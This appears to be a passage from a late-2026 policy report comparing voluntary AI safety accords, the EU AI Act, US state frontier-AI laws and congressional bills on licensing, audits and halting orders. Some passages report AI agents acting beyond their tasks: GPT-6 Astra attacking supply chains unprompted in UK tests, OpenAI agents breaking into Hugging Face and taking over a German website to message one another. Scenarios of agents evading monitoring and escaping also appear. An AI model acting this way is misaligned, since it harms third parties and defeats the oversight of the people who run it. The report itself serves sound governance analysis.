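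On 3 December members of the Force met the companies and set dates for the accord. According to CNA, the companies agreed that by 31 December 2026 they would form an internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how they would implement their internal controls. They committed to minimum standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. The White House announced only that the companies "will aim" to have the board committee meet by the end of January to review compliance.

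Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor's report that the meeting "adds heft" to a nonbinding agreement. The deadlines help because journalists and legislators can ask each company in January who its auditor is, but the White House stated no penalty for missing them. The order of the deadlines is also odd, since companies will hire their auditors a month before they have to settle the minimum standards. Nothing prevents a company from setting its own minimum so low that it passes easily.

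### The FTC inquiry

An FTC official confirmed on 30 September that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers, Reuters reported in *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI*. The inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, according to Axios' *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety*.

The FTC can demand documents and testimony and sue companies for deceiving consumers, which could give the accord some indirect legal force. If a company advertised that an independent auditor had checked its models when no real audit had taken place, the FTC could treat the claim as deceptive, even though no federal law requires the audit. A company that openly abandoned its audit would be harder to punish, because it would not have misled anyone.

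Ferguson is in an awkward position because he helps persuade the companies to cooperate as a member of the Force, while also chairing the FTC, which investigates them. He might be able to use what one body learns in the work of the other, but a company might also hope that signing the accord would make the FTC treat it more leniently. When Trump listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI, he named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA, but not the FTC.

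### Arguments over self-policing

The administration's first argument is competition with China. "The risk of not being first is high," Clayton told the Wall Street Journal, because falling behind would expose the United States to its adversaries. In terms of the race game, he is assuming that coming second is more dangerous than the technology itself. Trump also ranks the economic gains from AI above the public's worries, and has called fears about it a "hoax", according to CNN's *Trump announces leadership of AI task force* (2026). He also argues that the models are so complex that outsiders would struggle to inspect them, but the companies had just promised to let outside auditors do so.

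The better argument for voluntary accords is their flexibility. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that advances in technology had made a House task force's earlier legislative proposals obsolete. A voluntary accord takes one meeting to revise, as the December deadlines show, while a statute can take years. Clayton expects AI oversight to develop through discussion, and he compared it to the risk models that banks developed with the Federal Reserve and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which he used to lead. But both agencies have legal powers, and a bank cannot decline to be supervised. The comparison supports a law that sets firm duties and lets a regulator update the technical details.

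Some critics think the government has done too much. The risk consultancy Stratfor warned in *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) that limits on releasing and exporting frontier models could slow American innovation and help Chinese competitors. Others think the government has done too little. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center wants legal liability, regulation and changes to the race between developers, a race whose risks the public bears. Mackenzie Arnold of the legal research group LawAI thinks voluntary reports from AI companies are not enough and wants mandatory incident reporting, with powers to investigate.

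These complaints are compatible because the administration has been strict in some ways and lenient in others. It took two models off the market without publishing a standard, then agreed on a published standard that it cannot enforce. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* describes the result as case-by-case intervention without clear rules. Developers cannot know in advance what would satisfy the government, so they gain little by being careful, and a careless developer may escape notice until something goes wrong.

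### The British institute

The United Kingdom has relied on voluntary testing since November 2023, when it set up what is now the AI Security Institute. The institute is part of a government ministry and is not a regulator. The country has no statute on frontier AI, and the government's *Artificial intelligence update* of 7 September 2026 lists no bill for one.

It sometimes gets much more access than the public does. When it tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in 2025, the company gave it models that would not refuse harmful requests and unpublished details of the safeguards. In 2026 it tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release, with the filters that block hacking requests switched off. The Next Web reported in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* that, in a simulated environment, Astra attacked the software supply chain of targets outside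 its task in 29.2 percent of runs without being asked to, compared with 6.3 percent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. This would have been hard to discover using the public version, which has the filters on.

The institute also publishes more than an intelligence agency could. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) draws on tests of more than 30 models. The institute found ways round the safeguards of every system it tested, though in some cases this had become much harder. It has also released its testing software, Inspect, so other researchers can run similar tests and check its methods.

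But the institute cannot demand access to a model, delay its release or fine a company that refuses to cooperate. At a summit in November 2023, leading developers agreed that governments should test their models before release. Five months later, Politico's *Rishi Sunak promised to make AI safe. Big Tech's not playing ball* (2024) reported that only Google DeepMind had allowed anything close to pre-release testing. Access later improved, and the institute tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI before their release in late 2024.

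The institute's lack of power may encourage cooperation, because a company risks less by showing its weaknesses to testers who cannot punish it. But a developer with a troubling model has the most reason to keep testers out. Britain also depends on US government decisions, since most of the models it wants to test are American. If the unpublished US framework restricted sharing with foreign governments, the institute could lose its access without any British official having a say. The Astra tests suggest that it still had access to OpenAI's models as of summer 2026.

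### Have companies kept earlier promises?

An earlier accord of this kind dates from July 2023, when seven companies made eight commitments to the Biden White House. They agreed, among other things, to have outside experts test their models before release and to protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief would need to copy it. Nine more companies joined later. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, with 83 percent, but the average was a little over half. On protecting model weights, the average was 17 percent, and 11 companies scored zero.

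These scores measure disclosure, so a company with excellent security that it never described would score badly. The scores probably exaggerate the failure on model weights, because no sensible company publishes every detail of its defences. But that doesn't fully excuse the result, because a company can let an outside expert confirm that its security is adequate without revealing how it works. A promise gives the public little reassurance if nobody outside the company can tell whether it has been kept.

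At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies each promised to publish a safety framework by February 2025, describing which risks they would consider intolerable and what they would do about them. Four more companies signed up later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted 12 companies with published frameworks, or 60 percent of the signatories. Few companies had such a document before, so this is a real achievement for a promise with no penalty.

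Despite their number, the frameworks have restrained the companies only loosely, because each company sets its own limits and can change them. Anthropic did so when it dropped its pledge to pause. Signatories also promised to be open about their safety measures. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its commitments by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro that March without details of its safety tests (Time, *60 U.K. Lawmakers Accuse Google of Breaking AI Safety Pledge*). Google published a detailed report about a month after the release, so people were already using the model before outsiders could read about its dangers.

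Companies seem to keep voluntary promises most reliably when doing so is easy and anyone can check, so most signatories of the White House accord will probably have named an auditor by the end of December. They are most likely to neglect giving that auditor access to unreleased models and training records, which takes more effort and is much harder for outsiders to see. In early 2027, it will be worth checking whether any auditor has published the terms of its access and whether any has reported a failure serious enough to delay a model's release.

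## What the laws in force require

A company that breaks a voluntary promise about AI safety risks embarrassment but seldom a penalty. Some legislatures have made a few of these promises binding. The European Union has the broadest law and the strongest regulator. Congress has passed no law on frontier AI, but California has had one since January 2026, and laws in New York and Illinois take effect on 1 January 2027. These laws mainly require the largest developers to write down how they handle catastrophic risks, do what they wrote, and report serious accidents. None of them requires a developer to get permission before training or releasing a model.

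| Law | Developers covered | Main duties | Maximum penalty | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Those whose general-purpose models pose systemic risk, presumed above 10<sup>25</sup> operations | Test and secure models, reduce risks, report incidents | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties August 2025, fines August 2026 |
| California, SB 53 | Above 10<sup>26</sup> operations; most duties only with revenue over $500 million | Publish and follow a safety framework, report incidents, protect whistleblowers | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
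| New York, RAISE Act | As in California | Publish and follow a framework, report incidents, file ownership details | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | As in California | As in California, plus a yearly independent audit | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | January 2027, audits January 2028 |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | From 10<sup>26</sup> operations, with further conditions | Assess and reduce risks, monitor incidents | 30 million won (about $20,000) | January 2026 |

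### Counting operations

All five laws use training compute to determine which models they cover. For example, training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, at six operations per parameter per token, takes 6 × 400 billion × 15 trillion operations, or 3.6 × 10<sup>25</sup>. That is above the EU's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup>, so the developer would have to notify the European Commission within two weeks. California's SB 53 would not apply, because its threshold is 10<sup>26</sup>.

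The developer could still cross California's threshold later, because the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) also counts operations used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. This model would need another 6.4 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, nearly twice as many as its original training took.

Compute is fairly easy to check because the total has to match the number of chips, their speed and how long they ran. Suppose a developer used 10,000 chips, each with a top speed of 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, and got 40 percent of that speed in practice. Together the chips would perform 4 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations a second, or about 3.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations in 104 days. An inspector could compare these figures with electricity records or bills from a cloud provider.

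But compute is an imperfect measure of danger. If better methods halved the compute needed for a given ability each year, a model that takes 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train today would take 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> in two years. It would be just as dangerous, but California's law would no longer cover it. A small model can also gain much of a larger model's skill with little compute by training on its answers, and a model can solve harder problems when given more time to work on them. A developer can also use a great deal of compute and still produce a mediocre model.

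EU regulators can partly correct for this. Under Article 51 of the AI Act, the Commission can designate a model below the compute threshold as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are comparable to those of models above it. The Commission can also change the threshold, and a developer whose model is above it can argue that the model is an exception. California's Department of Technology can only recommend new definitions to the legislature, and must do so every year from January 2027. The department has to consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law will apply to them and whether outsiders can verify it. Both considerations favour keeping some measure of compute.

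The revenue test in the American laws is harder to defend. A start-up could raise $5 billion from investors, train one of the world's most capable models and sell nothing. It would not have to publish a safety framework, because money from investors does not count as revenue.

### The European Union

Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to test their models, including by trying to provoke bad behaviour, and to assess and reduce risks of large-scale harm in the EU. They must also report serious incidents and protect the model and its hardware against attack.

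A code of practice published in July 2025 sets out how to do this. Companies that sign it write a safety framework and report to the Commission's AI Office on each new model by about the time they release it. In most cases they must also let independent evaluators test the model. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Meta has the same duties under the Act but must show the Commission another way of meeting them.

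The duties began in August 2025, though developers have until August 2027 to make older models comply. The Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and evaluate a model itself, with access to the source code if necessary. It can also require a developer to reduce a risk, restrict a model, or withdraw it from the European market. Article 101 lets it fine companies that break the rules, refuse access or ignore such an order. For a company with a worldwide turnover of $20 billion, the maximum fine would be $600 million.

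The EU differs most clearly from the American states in its power to withdraw a model, but officials in the European crisis exercises found that nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded. The Act also mainly concerns models that companies put on the EU market, so it is less clear what the Commission could do about a dangerous model that a company in San Francisco used only internally.

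### California, New York and Illinois

California and New York both ended up with milder laws than their legislatures first passed. California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024 and signed SB 53 a year later, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). New York's original RAISE Act allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. Governor Kathy Hochul objected that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports. The amendments she signed in March 2026 brought the act close to California's law and cut the maximum penalties by 90 percent.

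Illinois used the same template for SB 315, which passed the House 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). A frontier AI bill this moderate can therefore win support from both parties.

California and New York both define catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a frontier model will contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage. The model must have helped to make a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded its developer's or user's control. The definition therefore includes active loss of control. It fits passive loss of control badly, because when officials gradually hand over their decisions to AI, the harm may not occur in a single incident.

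SB 53 mainly requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it. They must explain how they decide that a model could be dangerous, what they do in response, how they protect the model from theft, and how they use outside assessors. If a developer breaks its own framework, California's attorney general can sue. This partly fixes a weakness of the voluntary frameworks, which companies could ignore without legal consequences.

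But SB 53 still lets each company choose what to promise. A company can weaken its framework at any time if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days, so the law would not stop it from dropping a pledge to pause, as Anthropic did. The law may even encourage vague frameworks, since a precise promise is easier to break.

Large developers must also assess the risks of using their models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight, and send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of these assessments every three months. The requirement matters because the 2026 break-ins happened during companies' own tests. A developer in California can choose a different "reasonable" schedule, but in New York the regulator has to agree to it.

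SB 53 protects employees who report catastrophic dangers, but only those whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer in another team who noticed a problem would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. New York's act has no comparable protection.

New York has the stronger regulator. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* creates an office in the Department of Financial Services that can write detailed rules and add reporting requirements without waiting for the legislature. Collingridge recommended easily corrected measures of this kind. Under the act, a large developer must also file a disclosure statement and pay its share of the office's costs before it can develop or operate a frontier model in the state.

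That last rule resembles licensing, but the statement covers only details such as the company's owners, addresses and contacts. Nothing in the act lets the office reject a statement because the model is dangerous. A company that fails to file faces a penalty of $1,000 a day, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*. A full year of penalties would be $365,000, less than 0.1 percent of the revenue of even the smallest company covered.

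The larger penalties are also modest. In both California and New York, every frontier developer must report critical safety incidents, whatever its revenue, but only large developers can be penalized for failing to report. The start-up with $5 billion and no sales would break the law by hiding an accident, but California's attorney general could not fine it under SB 53.

### Who checks the developers

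Illinois is the first state to require frontier developers to hire an independent auditor. From 2028, companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic will need an annual audit, and the law sets rules on the auditor's access to information and on publishing the results. Wilson Sonsini (2026) notes that the framework duty also starts later than most of the law. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million in penalties for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The audits that companies promised in the White House accord carry no such penalty.

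*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the audit as covering a developer's compliance. If a company's framework allows it to release a model that can deceive its overseers, an auditor could still find that the company followed the framework perfectly. An audit would be much more useful if the auditor also had to judge whether the framework was good enough.

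California has regulated AI auditors before requiring frontier developers to hire them. Governor Newsom signed two laws in September 2026. AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors. An earlier version of the bill applied only to audits that another state law required, according to an analysis by the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. SB 813 requires a state agency to arrange for the designation of "independent verification organizations" with expertise in assessing AI risks by January 2028, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026).

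Under the original version of SB 813, private bodies would have certified models. If a certified model hurt someone, courts would have presumed that its developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise. Companies would have had a strong reason to seek certification, but also a reason to look for the most lenient certifier. The legislature dropped the idea. SB 53 only requires developers to describe how they use outside assessors, so California may end up with approved auditors before it requires any frontier audits, though Illinois could use those auditors.

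### One incident under three sets of rules

Suppose a large company sells a model that meets every threshold in Europe and the United States. At 9 a.m. on Monday 1 March 2027, the company's staff discover that an AI agent running on the model has evaded their monitoring and attacked a German hospital's computers. A patient has died, and the agent is still active.

Because more people could die, both California and New York give the company 24 hours to alert the police or another suitable authority. It then has to file its formal reports:

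- New York's AI office must receive one within 72 hours, by 9 a.m. on Thursday.
- The EU's AI Office must receive one "without undue delay". If the company signed the code, it has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and ten to report a death. That would shorten to two days if the attack had irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure.
- California's Office of Emergency Services must receive one within 15 days, by 16 March.

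Illinois would also require a report to its emergency agency and attorney general within 72 hours, according to the Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026).

The company could try to delay its report by investigating slowly. This is harder in New York than in California, because New York's 72 hours can start as soon as the company knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, while California's 15 days start when the company discovers the incident.

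The authorities would then have very different powers. The Commission could demand the agent's records, test the model, and order the company to fix it or take it off the European market. California's emergency office would review the report and could forward it to the governor, the legislature or the federal government, but SB 53 does not let it order the company to shut anything down. New York's office could also forward the report and could write rules requiring more information after an incident, but the RAISE Act does not let it order a shutdown either.

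If the company had followed its framework and reported on time, it might owe no penalty under either state law, though the patient's family could still sue under ordinary law. The American rules therefore mainly inform officials, who would need some other legal power to stop the agent.

Less harmful incidents may not be reportable in California or New York. Nobody is known to have died or been injured in the attack on Hugging Face, and the damage was apparently far below $1 billion. The only reporting category that might fit is for a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. That category excludes deception during a test designed to provoke it. OpenAI's agents were being tested on hacking, and it is unclear whether that counts as a test designed to provoke deception, so a company's lawyers could plausibly argue that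 no report was due. A law meant to give governments early warning should clearly cover the most important warning incident of 2026. The simplest fix would be to make any unauthorised entry into another organisation's systems reportable, even if nobody is hurt.

### South Korea and China

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Developers of the largest models must assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life and maintain a system for responding to safety incidents. These duties apply only if the model also uses the most advanced technology and could seriously affect people's lives, safety or rights. The science ministry can investigate and order a company to correct a violation. The maximum fine is $20,000, which is negligible for a frontier developer, and the government promised not to impose any fines for at least the first year. The law's effect therefore depends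 largely on whether companies obey the ministry's orders.

Since August 2023, China has required companies that offer the public generative AI capable of influencing public opinion to undergo a security assessment and file details of their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China. China has no compute threshold for frontier models. In practice, officials can block a model before its public release, which is closer to licensing than anything in the EU or the American states. But the assessment focuses largely on the model's possible output, especially on politics. The rules also exempt research and models that companies do not offer to the public in China, so they would not cover many of the cases in which a developer lost control of a model during its own tests. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law that took effect in January 2026 calls for better monitoring of AI risks but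 gives developers few specific duties.

### Enforcement so far

These laws have produced documents, but by early December 2026 neither the European Commission nor California's attorney general appeared to have announced a fine against a frontier developer under the rules described here. The lack of announced fines is weak evidence that companies are complying, because the Commission had been able to impose fines for only four months and does not have to publish its requests for information.

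An early dispute in California shows how hard it may be to prove a violation. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required for models with high hacking ability. OpenAI replied that the requirement applied only if a model could also work autonomously for long periods. The dispute was about the meaning of OpenAI's own document, and a court might have struggled to call the company's reading unreasonable.

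The public also cannot see how many incidents companies have reported. SB 53 keeps the reports confidential because they could reveal trade secrets or help attackers. California's emergency office must publish an anonymised summary every year from January 2027, and New York's office from January 2028. If California's first summary contains no incidents for 2026, the most likely explanation will be that the law's definition of an incident is too narrow.

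### The fight over preemption

Preemption means that federal law overrides state law. Congress can preempt state laws by passing a statute, but a president cannot cancel them by executive order. The technology industry first sought preemption through Congress. But in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

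President Trump then tried to achieve a similar result without a statute. In Executive Order 14365 of December 2025, he told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and barred states with "onerous" laws from some federal broadband money. In July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy statement under which federal rules would override conflicting state laws like Colorado's AI Act, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law.

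Federal pressure can weaken or stop state AI legislation without a court ruling. Colorado replaced its act with a weaker one in May 2026, before any court had ruled on lawsuits from xAI and the Justice Department. In Utah, Republican legislator Doug Fiefia proposed a frontier AI bill much like California's. The White House wrote to the state Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to this "unfixable bill", and the bill died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Other causes may have contributed to the outcomes in both states. Fiefia still won the Republican primary in June, beating a sitting state senator with 69.5 percent of the vote.

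The industry mainly argues that companies need one set of rules. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted. Its president, Matt Schruers, pointed to laws that require websites to verify users' ages while restricting the personal data they can use to do it. He also warned that small businesses might withdraw from states where compliance was too difficult, Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*.

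CCIA estimates that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. But $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from an assumed increase in AI use, and the estimate covers every kind of state AI law, so we can learn very little from it about the cost of SB 53.

The patchwork argument is weak when applied to the current frontier AI laws. Their heaviest duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, and the three states use nearly the same definitions. A company can meet all three states' reporting deadlines by following the shortest one. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) concludes that the three states have in effect created a national framework. The argument would be stronger if 20 states each required a separate audit by an auditor on that state's register.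 Legislators in California and Illinois evidently see some value in uniform rules, since both states' laws override local rules on frontier AI.

Opponents of preemption argue that states have acted because Congress has not, and that Congress and other states can learn from these states' experiments. In June 2026, 203 state legislators from 42 states signed a letter against a House draft that would have frozen state AI laws for three years. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," Fiefia said at a panel in December. Alan Butler, who runs EPIC, wants Congress to adopt the strongest protections that states have developed.

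Fiefia also said that the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines. This is surely right in the long run for loss of control, because an escaped AI agent would not stay within one state and no state can negotiate with China. But it does not justify removing state laws before federal law replaces them. If Congress did that, no American law written specifically for frontier developers would require them to publish a safety framework or report a loss of control.

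Democratic victories in November made that outcome less likely. The leading House bill would now leave stronger state laws in place. Lau and colleagues expect that states may move faster than Congress, since Democrats won full control of six more state governments. California and New York have prepared for federal rules. Either state can let a developer meet its incident-reporting duty by following a federal standard that is at least as strict. Congress has not yet created such a standard, but if it does, a company could follow one reporting standard across the country.

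## What the bills before Congress would add

By early December 2026, members of Congress had written four proposals that go further than any state law on frontier AI. Three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and the fourth would ban superintelligence.

| Proposal | Sponsors | Stage on 4 December 2026 | Main rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Lori Trahan (Democrat) | Rewrite of a House bill from July | Private verifiers check the largest developers |
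| MONITOR Act | Adam Schiff (Democrat) | New Senate bill | No release of an advanced model without approval |
| SAFE AI Act | Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs (Democrats), Celeste Maloy (Republican) | Discussion draft in the House | Government evaluators work inside developers, and a regulator can limit the pace of development |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Bernie Sanders (independent), Greg Casar (Democrat) | S. 5493 and H.R. 10538 | Ban on superintelligence, and a pause above 10<sup>25</sup> operations |

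In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) consider SAFE the strongest of the first three, mainly because it is the first to deal directly with recursive self-improvement. When the sponsors announced an outline of the bill in November, they promised safety frameworks, incident reporting, civil penalties and emergency powers, but did not mention embedded evaluators, liability or limits on the pace of development (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Beyer was still asking for comments, so the most ambitious provisions may be the easiest to lose.

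The FRONTIER Act started as a bipartisan bill by Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte. The July version would have stopped states from adding their own requirements for audits, incident reporting and risk disclosure. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Trahan's rewrite would override only weaker state laws and would require disclosure and audits of recursive self-improvement. Obernolte has not signed on to the changes.

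### One company under four laws

Suppose a company called Northgate earns $8 billion a year and has spent $12 billion on AI development over the past three years. On 1 October 2027 it finishes training a model with 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations and starts using it to help design the next one. The model proposes experiments, writes the code and analyses the results, while Northgate's researchers check a small sample. The company plans to start selling the model on 1 January 2028. Suppose also that one of the four proposals became law on 1 July 2027.

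Under the FRONTIER Act, Northgate could go ahead on both dates without permission. It would have to publish a safety framework and pay for a yearly audit of whether it followed that framework. *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, from the opinion newsletter Amuse on X, describes a further duty in the July text for companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. Northgate meets both tests, so it would also need a verifier licensed by the Commerce Department to judge whether the framework was good enough, including for models it uses only in-house. The Illinois audit, by contrast, appears to check only compliance. In an emergency, the government could suspend the model's development or deployment, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress’s Best*.

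The MONITOR Act would require Northgate to get approval before selling the model in January. As Hashim and colleagues describe the bill, the approval applies to release, so Northgate could apparently let the model design its successor from October without approval. This would be a serious gap, because a developer can lose control of a model before selling it.

SAFE would close that gap, but too late for this model. It would require government evaluators to test a model like this before Northgate used it in-house, and the model would have to meet government safety standards. Most of these provisions would start on 1 January 2029, 18 months after the bill became law. Until then, the Commerce Secretary could stop Northgate only with an emergency order. By then, evaluators would be testing a successor to this model, perhaps several generations later.

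How much this delay matters depends on how quickly AI research speeds up. Kokotajlo assumes that the extra speed AI gives programmers doubles every five months, which would mean about twelvefold growth in 18 months. A new agency needs time to hire people and consult on standards, and courts could overturn rules that it wrote carelessly. But some duties need less preparation, so Congress could make companies admit evaluators and disclose their use of AI in research within a few months, and leave the detailed safety standards until later.

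Under the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, Northgate could not lawfully have trained the model while the pause was in force, because the training took 20 times as many operations as the limit allows. The people responsible would risk up to 20 years in prison, and federal prosecutors would have to bring the criminal case.

### Who tests the models

FRONTIER and MONITOR would rely on private verifiers paid by developers. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes this approach, argues that competing verifiers can improve their methods faster than Congress can amend a statute. The government would hold all verifiers to one public standard, the "adequate mitigation of catastrophic risk", and could revoke a verifier's licence if its work was poor.

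The July version of FRONTIER therefore has a binding federal safety standard, so Hashim and colleagues go slightly too far, at least for that version, when they write that the bill has none. But the standard is very general, and a private verifier decides how to apply it. Suppose Northgate's verifier requires a person to approve every experiment, while a competitor's verifier accepts a weekly review. Both companies could say they had adequately reduced the risk.

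Having developers pay their own verifiers also creates a conflict of interest. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote California's register of AI auditors, raises this problem in Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). A verifier that fails Northgate may lose a large customer long before officials notice a more lenient verifier's bad work. Revoking a verifier's licence is also a weak remedy if officials discover its bad work only after a catastrophe. To address the conflict, Commerce could assign the verifiers and charge developers a fee to cover the cost.

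Government evaluators don't depend on AI companies for business, but there may be too few of them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that a similar blueprint, which requires an assessment before a model is released, would be effective only if CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up with every frontier model. The institute adds that, with only about five frontier companies, government testing could be faster and more independent than building a private testing industry from nothing.

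That is a good argument for SAFE. Ten evaluators at each of five companies would be only 50 people, which a government can afford even if it has to pay them far more than ordinary civil servants. Finding them would be harder, since many of the best candidates already work for the companies. MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Bill Would Task NIST With Tracking Self-Improving AI* describes a smaller bill that could help CAISI build expertise first. The bill would let CAISI ask developers in voluntary tests how much AI research their models do without human review.

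Evaluators who work inside a company for years could come to share its outlook or hope for a job there. American regulators have long stationed examiners inside the largest banks, and this did not prevent the 2008 financial crisis. Congress could reduce the risk by rotating evaluators between companies and barring them from working for a developer for a few years after they leave. The bar would make evaluators harder to recruit, so the job would need to pay well.

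Evaluators inside a company would also make it harder to hide a problem. In May 2026, OpenAI's agents took over a German website and used it to leave messages for one another. According to *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* (Irwin, 2026), the public learned of this only in September, and OpenAI officials had reportedly known for weeks. An evaluator with access to the company's internal systems might have told the government the same day.

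### Licensing and halting orders

Licensing and a power to block models differ most when officials are slow or reluctant to act. If the Commerce Department has not decided by 1 January, Northgate would have to wait under a licensing law, but under a blocking power it could go ahead until the government ordered it to stop. A president opposed to limits on AI could make a blocking power useless by appointing a Commerce Secretary who never used it. The same president could undermine licensing by having every model approved, but an official would still have to sign each approval and answer for it later.

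The disadvantage of licensing is that it delays harmless models too. Hashim and colleagues note that MONITOR would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. Putting it into law would be an improvement if Congress also required published criteria, deadlines and a right of appeal, which the current arrangement lacks.

Representative Pramila Jayapal would go further and license companies as well as models. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) describes her framework, which is not yet a bill. An AI company worth at least $1 billion would need Congress's approval to operate, and high-risk systems would also need approval before release. Congress is badly suited to deciding which companies may operate, because its members know little about whether a company's models are safe and the votes would attract heavy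 lobbying.

An emergency order to halt a model is faster than a licence, but it works only if the law lets officials act early enough. Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown, with penalties of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Northgate earns about $22 million a day, so the maximum penalty would take nearly all its revenue. But the bill covers only systems that companies offer to others, and it excludes incidents during structured testing. It would probably not have covered the Hugging Face attack, even though Lieu introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in that attack.

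Anthropic's draft bill, which leaked in October, would make it much harder for the government to halt a model. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that the government could do so only if the model posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. Only risks from biological weapons, hacking or a model that its developer can no longer control would count. The Commerce Department would also have to persuade a federal judge in Washington, and no other federal agency could suspend the model.

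It is reasonable to involve a judge, because an official who can stop any model could use that power against a political opponent, and the administration had already taken two of Anthropic's models off the market without publishing its reasons. But an escaped agent could copy itself to thousands of computers while lawyers prepared their arguments, so it would be better to let the government halt a model at once and require it to justify the order to a judge within a few days. The July version of FRONTIER comes closer to this, since it allows emergency orders with administrative review and limited court review.

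Hashim argues in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (2026) that the company's draft could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. Six weeks after the leak, Amodei published a stronger outline. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), the outline included risk assessments before training, embedded evaluators and government authority to block unsafe models. It is hard to tell whether Anthropic had changed its mind or was responding to criticism. Either way, legislators should pay more attention to the exact text a company gives them than to its essays.

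Fathom also points out that officials need a way to make a company fix a known problem before a catastrophe is imminent, which emergency powers may not provide. If evaluators found that Northgate's model sometimes hides what it is doing, but saw no sign of an immediate attack, an emergency order might not be lawful. SAFE could handle this better than FRONTIER, because a model could fail to meet the government's standards before anyone was in danger.

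### Liability to third parties

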